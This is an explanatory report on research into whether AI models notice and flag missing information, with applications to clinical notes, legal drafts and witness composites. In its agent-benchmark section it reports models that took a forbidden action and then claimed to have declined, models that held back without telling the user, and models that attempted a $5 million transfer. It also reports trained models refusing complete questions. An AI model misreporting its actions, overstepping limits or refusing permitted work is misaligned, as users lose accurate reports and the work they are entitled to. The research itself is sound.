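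Candidates are more useful for pictures, which have no equivalent of "not named". *TeLL Me what you cant see* (2025) describes earlier work that generated several sketches from one poor photograph to improve the chance of a match. *CG-GAN* (2019), a composite tool, lets a user freeze some features of a face while the rest continue to change. An operator could freeze the moustache a witness remembers and vary the chin.

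The candidates may still be too alike, so the operator should check that the chins in the finished pictures really differ.

Ranges suit quantities such as ages, dates and doses. "In her fifties" is more useful than "age not stated" and less likely to be wrong than "54". But a model can also invent the limits of a range, for example by converting "a few weeks" into "two to four weeks". The note should keep the doctor's words unless the doctor supplies numbers.

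Even if a model keeps the phrase "a few weeks", the next piece of software may convert it to 21 days because its database accepts only a number. The database needs separate fields for the earliest and latest possible dates, or a text field for the original phrase. Readers can also do little with a very wide range, such as "between one day and one year".

### Blurring what a witness doesn't remember

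Scott and colleagues propose composite software that blurs each feature according to the witness's confidence. A witness who remembers a man's moustache but not his chin would get a sharp moustache and a blurred chin. The operator could adjust the blur to trade precision for accuracy. They were still researching the idea in 2023, so their experiment, which used written descriptions and ordinary composites, doesn't show whether the blurring works.

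The interviewer would need to record confidence separately for each part of the face. *IdentiFace* (2026), which describes a system for generating suspects' faces, uses a written template with eight headings, including hair, eyes, nose and ears. A version for witnesses could add a confidence rating and a "not seen" option under each heading. The "not seen" option matters because AI can fill in hidden features, as it did when *IdentiFace* used it to remove sunglasses and hats from training photographs.

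Blurring puts the warning in the picture itself, so people can't leave it out when they share the picture, as they can with a separate confidence score. The Intercept (2025) reports that Parabon NanoLabs, a US company that predicts faces from DNA, offers police a colour composite with a "corresponding measure of confidence". Anyone who shares the composite without that measure omits the warning.

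However, a blur hides fine detail better than it hides size or colour. A blurred face still shows the approximate width of the nose and the shade of the skin. If the witness doesn't know the suspect's skin colour, blurring a colour picture won't help, and a written description is safer. Blurring also can't correct a feature that the witness remembers confidently but wrongly.

The eyes, nose and mouth most need blurring, but they also matter most for recognising a familiar face. A composite that blurs them could therefore show sharp hair around a vague face, and few viewers would recognise the man. A naming experiment with sharp and blurred composites could test this.

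Viewers may also use AI to sharpen a blurred picture. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, warns that using generative AI on poor-quality images may make a face-recognition search less likely to return the right person. Police who publish a blurred composite should explain that the blur is deliberate, and should not sharpen the picture themselves to search a database.

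## Training and testing models to signal that an input is not enough

A model's existing tendencies limit what better instructions and forms can achieve. Developers can also train a model to point out gaps in its input, but they then need to test whether the training worked.

A model that handles an incomplete input well detects that something is missing, tells the user, and names the missing item or asks for it. An AI scribe could fail at any of these steps. It might not detect that the doctor never named the inhaler, or it might detect the gap and write "salbutamol" anyway. It might also ask "Can you give more details?", which doesn't tell the doctor what to supply.

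### Detecting a gap without mentioning it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared the first two abilities in ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of its 1,000 questions, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which could refer to any of three films. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. But when given the questions to answer, they nearly always answered, and no model included a clarifying question in more than about 5% of its responses to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less, although no passage can show which film the user meant.

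The 60% to 80% scores overstate how well the models tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would score 100%.

Some newer models show the same gap. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gave AI agents ambiguous data-analysis tasks. On one set of tasks, Gemini 3 Flash acknowledged the ambiguity in its working in 64% of runs, while GPT-5.4 Nano never did. At most 4% of any model's final answers presented its assumption to the user as something they could change.

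Recognizing that an input is incomplete and asking for the right missing item are separate skills. In *FinInteract* (2026), which used incomplete financial questions, models' clarifying questions touched on a missing company, measure or period 85% to 100% of the time, but never on a missing recognition policy (an accounting rule about when to record an item). Even relevant clarifying questions often didn't lead to a correct answer. GPT-5 resolved 57% of the financial questions with a missing period, but at most 23% of those with a missing company or measure.

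*ClarEval* (2026) describes three ways coding agents fail to clarify a request. They silently assume the most likely meaning, ask a question too general to be useful, or state an assumption of their own, such as "I will assume the data is sorted". The user can see a stated assumption, so it isn't false specificity, but the user may have to get the work redone if it is wrong.

### The detection-to-abstention gap

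*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which let an AI judge check whether the reasoning mentioned the missing information. The models did well on complete questions but declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of those with missing information. They often answered even after noting that something was missing.

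The researchers first tried plain reinforcement learning on two downloadable models. In this kind of training, a model produces several responses to each question, a rule scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. These were the scores:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Missing information | none exists | 0 | 1 |

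The scores determine how cautious the model should become. Let q be the probability that the question is complete, and c the model's chance of answering correctly if it is. Answering then earns qc points on average, and declining earns (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. Declining is better only when

q < 1/(2 + c)

If the model always answers complete questions correctly, c is 1, so it should decline only when the chance that something is missing exceeds two thirds. That threshold may be reasonable for a maths exercise, but not when the missing information could be a patient's allergies. If the model lost 3 points for answering an incomplete question, instead of none, it should decline whenever the chance that something is missing exceeds one third.

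The table shows how often each model detected that information was missing from an incomplete question, and how often it declined to answer. The prompt included an instruction to check for missing information first. Judge-Then-Solve is Gu and colleagues' own method.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, detected / declined | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, detected / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% / 18.6% | 52.9% / 21.1% |
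| Prompt | 56.5% / 52.7% | 72.8% / 65.8% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% / 52.7% | 69.4% / 63.6% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% / 88.5% | 72.9% / 72.4% |

Plain reinforcement learning narrowed but didn't close the gap. Elsewhere the paper gives Qwen's detection rate after this training as 77.8%, which would leave a gap of 14 percentage points instead of 6. The prompt made the models decline about as often as the training did, without requiring any training.

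### Judge first, then solve

Judge-Then-Solve makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before it tries to answer. The training has two stages:

1. The researchers fine-tune the model on 1,091 AI-written examples. In each one, the reasoning begins with a fixed block that reviews the information provided, checks whether anything essential is missing, and concludes "answerable" or "unanswerable". After "unanswerable", the reasoning stops and the response declines.
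2. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for keeping to this format, for acting on its own verdict, and for the outcome, using the scores above. A small adjustment of up to 0.1 points applies only to failures. It favours shorter reasoning when the model should have declined, and longer reasoning when it failed to solve a complete question.

After this training, both models declined more than 99% of the time when they detected a gap. DeepSeek also became much better at detecting gaps. Qwen detected no more gaps than it had with the prompt, so the training didn't help with the roughly 27% it still missed.

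After training, the models also withheld some answers they should have given. The original models answered every complete question, but the trained DeepSeek declined 7.6% of them and the trained Qwen 5.3%. The share of complete questions answered correctly fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen. But responses to incomplete questions shrank from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350, which makes the models cheaper to run.

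The training questions were mainly mathematical, but the test also covered history, science and medical diagnosis, so the habit seems to carry over to other subjects. However, the researchers ran each training set-up only once, and another run might give somewhat different rates.

### Discouraging reasoning after the gap

A model that keeps reasoning after it finds that information is missing has more opportunities to fill it in. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports that models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, although they had usually identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning. They often then estimated the missing number. In an experiment, 83 people spent about as long on both kinds of question and recognised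 unanswerable ones more reliably than the models did.

The researchers therefore trained models with a reward that penalises reasoning after the gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here a is 1 if the model responds correctly (by answering or declining, as appropriate) and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions the missing information. If a model first mentions the missing information in sentence 10, writes 40 sentences in total and correctly declines to answer, it scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 30/40, or about 0.63. If it stops after 12 sentences instead, it scores about 0.92.

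A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later. The researchers checked for this and found that the models shortened their reasoning instead.

They trained four small models, three with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and one with 8 billion. The share of unanswerable questions that the models declined rose by 17.5 percentage points on average, although the paper's abstract gives the gain as 14.7%. Reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points when training only penalized length. The 3-point drop includes both wrong answers and questions the models wrongly declined, so it doesn't show how often they became too cautious. Rewarding correct responses without penalizing length lowered accuracy by only 2 points but hardly shortened the reasoning.

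This kind of training can easily make a model too cautious. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) explains that declining is easier to learn than answering. To earn a reward for declining, a model only has to detect that the evidence is insufficient, but when the evidence is sufficient, it has to detect this and also answer correctly. The paper therefore adds irrelevant material to some of the sufficient evidence, so that the model learns to answer despite it. An AI scribe would need similar training because clinical transcripts are full of small talk.

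### Signals inside the model

A developer could also look inside the model for signs that an input is not enough. When a language model processes a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, even when they go on to answer an unsolvable one.

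In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's hidden state whether a question is unanswerable, on six downloadable models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They scored each probe by how often it rated a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes scored 0.94 to 0.98 on average when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. They scored 0.77 to 0.97 when trained on one set of maths problems and tested on another, and 0.77 to 0.90 when trained and tested on different sets of questions about written passages. When probes trained on one type of question were tested on the other type, results ranged from excellent to worse than guessing, depending on the model and the layer. A probe trained on exam questions might therefore fail on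 witness statements.

Probes trained on single questions also failed in conversations. The researchers wrote 423 conversations in which the user revealed one requirement at a time. In 74% to 98% of them, depending on the model, the probe signaled that the model had enough information an average of one or two turns too early. Probes trained on the conversations did much better, but so did a simple classifier that used only the user's words.

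The researchers then used the probe as a gate. With single questions, the model declined whenever the probe estimated the chance of a gap at above 50%. The model behaved correctly more often than with no gate, but less often than with a one-line prompt telling it to decline when appropriate. In two of the four models tested, the gate blocked 94% to 99% of maths questions. Half of the maths questions were answerable, so the gate blocked at least 88% of those the models should have attempted.

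In conversations, the gate made the model ask a clarifying question, which simulated users answered. The table shows how often the conversations ended with a correct result. The recap prompt instructed the model to restate everything the user had said and then give its final answer. The perfect gate detected missing information without error.

| Model | No gate | Probe gate | Perfect gate | Recap prompt |
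|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.4% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 83.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 59.8% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 82.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.6% | 58.4% | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 81.1% | 85.3% | 86.1% | 85.6% |

Between 12% and 26% of the probe gate's questions came when the user had already given enough information. But better detection would have helped little, because Qwen did worse even with a perfect gate than with no gate. The larger problem was that the models used the answers poorly. Similarly, the software that updated clinical notes after a doctor's reply sometimes made the notes worse.

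A developer can also change the hidden state instead of only reading it. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of questions that differ in one detail, such as "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" and the same question about "the 2006 film". They averaged the hidden states for each kind of question, subtracted one average from the other, and added the result to the model's hidden state as it answered:

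r = average for ambiguous questions − average for clear questions

new hidden state = old hidden state + m × r/‖r‖

Dividing by ‖r‖, the length of r, means that m alone sets the strength of the change. The researchers computed each direction from only 64 pairs. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B and also tested Llama-3.2-3B.

Adding this *abstention direction* in some of the middle layers made Qwen decline more ambiguous questions, and subtracting it made Qwen decline fewer. For example, the researchers asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. The unaltered model answered 1940, while the altered model responded with a question about which bill they meant. Adding the direction also made the model decline more of the clear questions. The method needs no retraining but requires access to the model's internal numbers, so users of a commercial chatbot can't apply it.

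The directions for different reasons to decline also overlap slightly. When asked about a character who doesn't exist, the model at first said that it was uncertain, but after the researchers subtracted the direction for refusing harmful requests, it named an invented actress. A developer who makes a model less likely to refuse harmless requests should therefore check whether it has also become more likely to invent details.

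### Checking whether other readings lead to other answers

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, estimate ambiguity without looking inside the model. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has one answer for the 1967 film (Sterling Holloway) and another for the 2016 film (Scarlett Johansson). Their method, CircleClar, works as follows:

1. Ask the model several times to list every plausible answer.
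2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that only that answer is right, for example by adding "1967".
3. Put the rewritten question to the model several times, and keep the answer only if the model reliably returns to it.
4. If no answers remain, decline. If one remains, give it. If two or more remain, ask the user which meaning they intended.

The researchers tested four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.5, on 1,000 ambiguous questions. They compared each list of answers with the valid answers that the model could give when the question was clear. The score, out of 100, combines the share of listed answers that were right with the share of right answers that the list included. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, CircleClar scored 46.3, while asking the model once to list all plausible answers scored 24.5. With GPT-5.5, the scores were 49.3 and 46.9.

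A strong model therefore gains little from the method, which takes many extra requests. If the model lists answers five times, finds three different ones and answers each rewritten question five times, the total is 5 + 3 × (1 + 5), or 23 requests, instead of one. But the method rarely found false alternatives for questions with only one answer, so it should seldom ask a needless question.

A more serious weakness of the method as a safeguard against false specificity is that it counts only the answers the model has learned. A model that has learned about the 2016 film but not the 1967 one will find a single answer and give it, although the question is still underdetermined. Tang and colleagues intend this, because such a model has no alternative to offer, but the user still receives a guess that looks like a fact.

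### Testing with complete and stripped inputs

A fair test uses pairs of inputs, one complete and one with a necessary detail removed. The model should answer the complete input and say what is missing from the other. If the test used only incomplete inputs, a model that always declined to answer would get a perfect score.

*Abstention recall* is the share of incomplete inputs on which the model declines to answer, and *over-abstention* is the share of complete inputs on which it declines. Abstention *precision* is the share of refusals that are justified, which depends on how common incomplete inputs are. After Judge-Then-Solve training, DeepSeek declined 88.5% of incomplete questions and 7.6% of complete ones. If half of all questions are incomplete, about 92% of its refusals are justified. If only one in ten is incomplete, about 56% are. A tool that does well in a balanced test may therefore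 annoy users whose inputs are mostly complete.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. The researchers copied some of the maths and science questions and deleted everything before the final question in each copy.

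Most of the 20 models Kirichenko and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current products. The findings about training may be less dated. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science. In one family of models, supervised fine-tuning on example answers sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context. They suggest that the examples included too few incomplete questions. Naboulsi's study found that most of the rise in fabricated citations also occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

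Their benchmark counts a partial answer as abstention. This is reasonable for a short question but too lenient for a clinical note, because a note that marks smoking as "not stated" but invents a date for the cough would pass. Testers should score each detail separately, as Mohammadi did with three-part questions. The benchmark also used an AI judge to classify which responses counted as declining. Its labels matched human labels on only 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may not be real.

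Developers should also test models on material unlike their training data. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a study of Qwen3-14B, treats improvement in choosing which questions to answer as weaker evidence than reliable abstention across datasets.

### Agents that stop without saying why

In *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models use software tools to complete tasks such as booking travel or preparing a briefing. Each of the benchmark's 263 pairs of tasks has one version that is safe to carry out and another with a single problem, such as a missing detail or two records that disagree. A model passes a pair only if it carries out the safe version and explicitly declines or asks a question in the other. A model that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses between the two at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

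The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. They reached these scores in different ways:

| Model | Acted when it should | Declined or asked when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |

The overall scores are almost identical, but an organisation that fears invented details more than delays would prefer the second profile. Models did worst on conflicting evidence, passing an average of 28% of pairs, which is a concern for anyone who gives a model several witness statements or medical records at once.

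Liu and colleagues checked both what the model did and what it told the user. In tasks where it should have held back, they found four outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back but did not say so | 17.8% |
| Neither held back nor objected | 19.7% |
| Took the action, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

In the second outcome, the model did no harm, but the user couldn't have known there was a problem. A scribe that silently omits an allergy it couldn't hear would leave its user equally unaware.

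In other cases, a model was safe only by luck. Three models tried to transfer $5 million in the simulation and failed only because the account didn't hold enough money. A tester who looked only at the account afterwards would have concluded that the models had not attempted the transfer. Likewise, a tester who finds no invented date in a note should check whether the software detected that the date was missing or had no field for one.

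### Building tests for notes, drafts and faces

None of these studies tested clinical notes, legal filings or generated faces. Most used short questions or maths problems, where one missing fact usually makes the whole question unanswerable. For a note or a filing, the input may settle most details and leave only a few open, so the model has to complete some parts and decline to fill in others.

A hospital could build a suitable test from consultations in which the doctor stated everything the note requires. Testers would remove one detail at a time, such as the inhaler's name, and check whether the draft marked that detail as missing and kept all the others. The second check matters most in a long document. The Judge-Then-Solve models declined 5.3% to 7.6% of complete questions. If a model wrongly marked settled details as missing at the same rates, a note with 20 settled details would contain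 between one and two such errors on average. A law firm could run the same test with a client's account, removing the date or the sum.

To test a tool that generates faces, testers could use pairs of witness descriptions, one of which leaves out the chin. To pass on that incomplete description, the tool would have to ask about the chin before generating the face, blur the chin, or list it as a feature the witness didn't describe. Testers should also check that the tool doesn't blur or question features the witness did describe. A tool that returns only a sharp face would fail the test on every incomplete description, even if the face happened to look like the offender.
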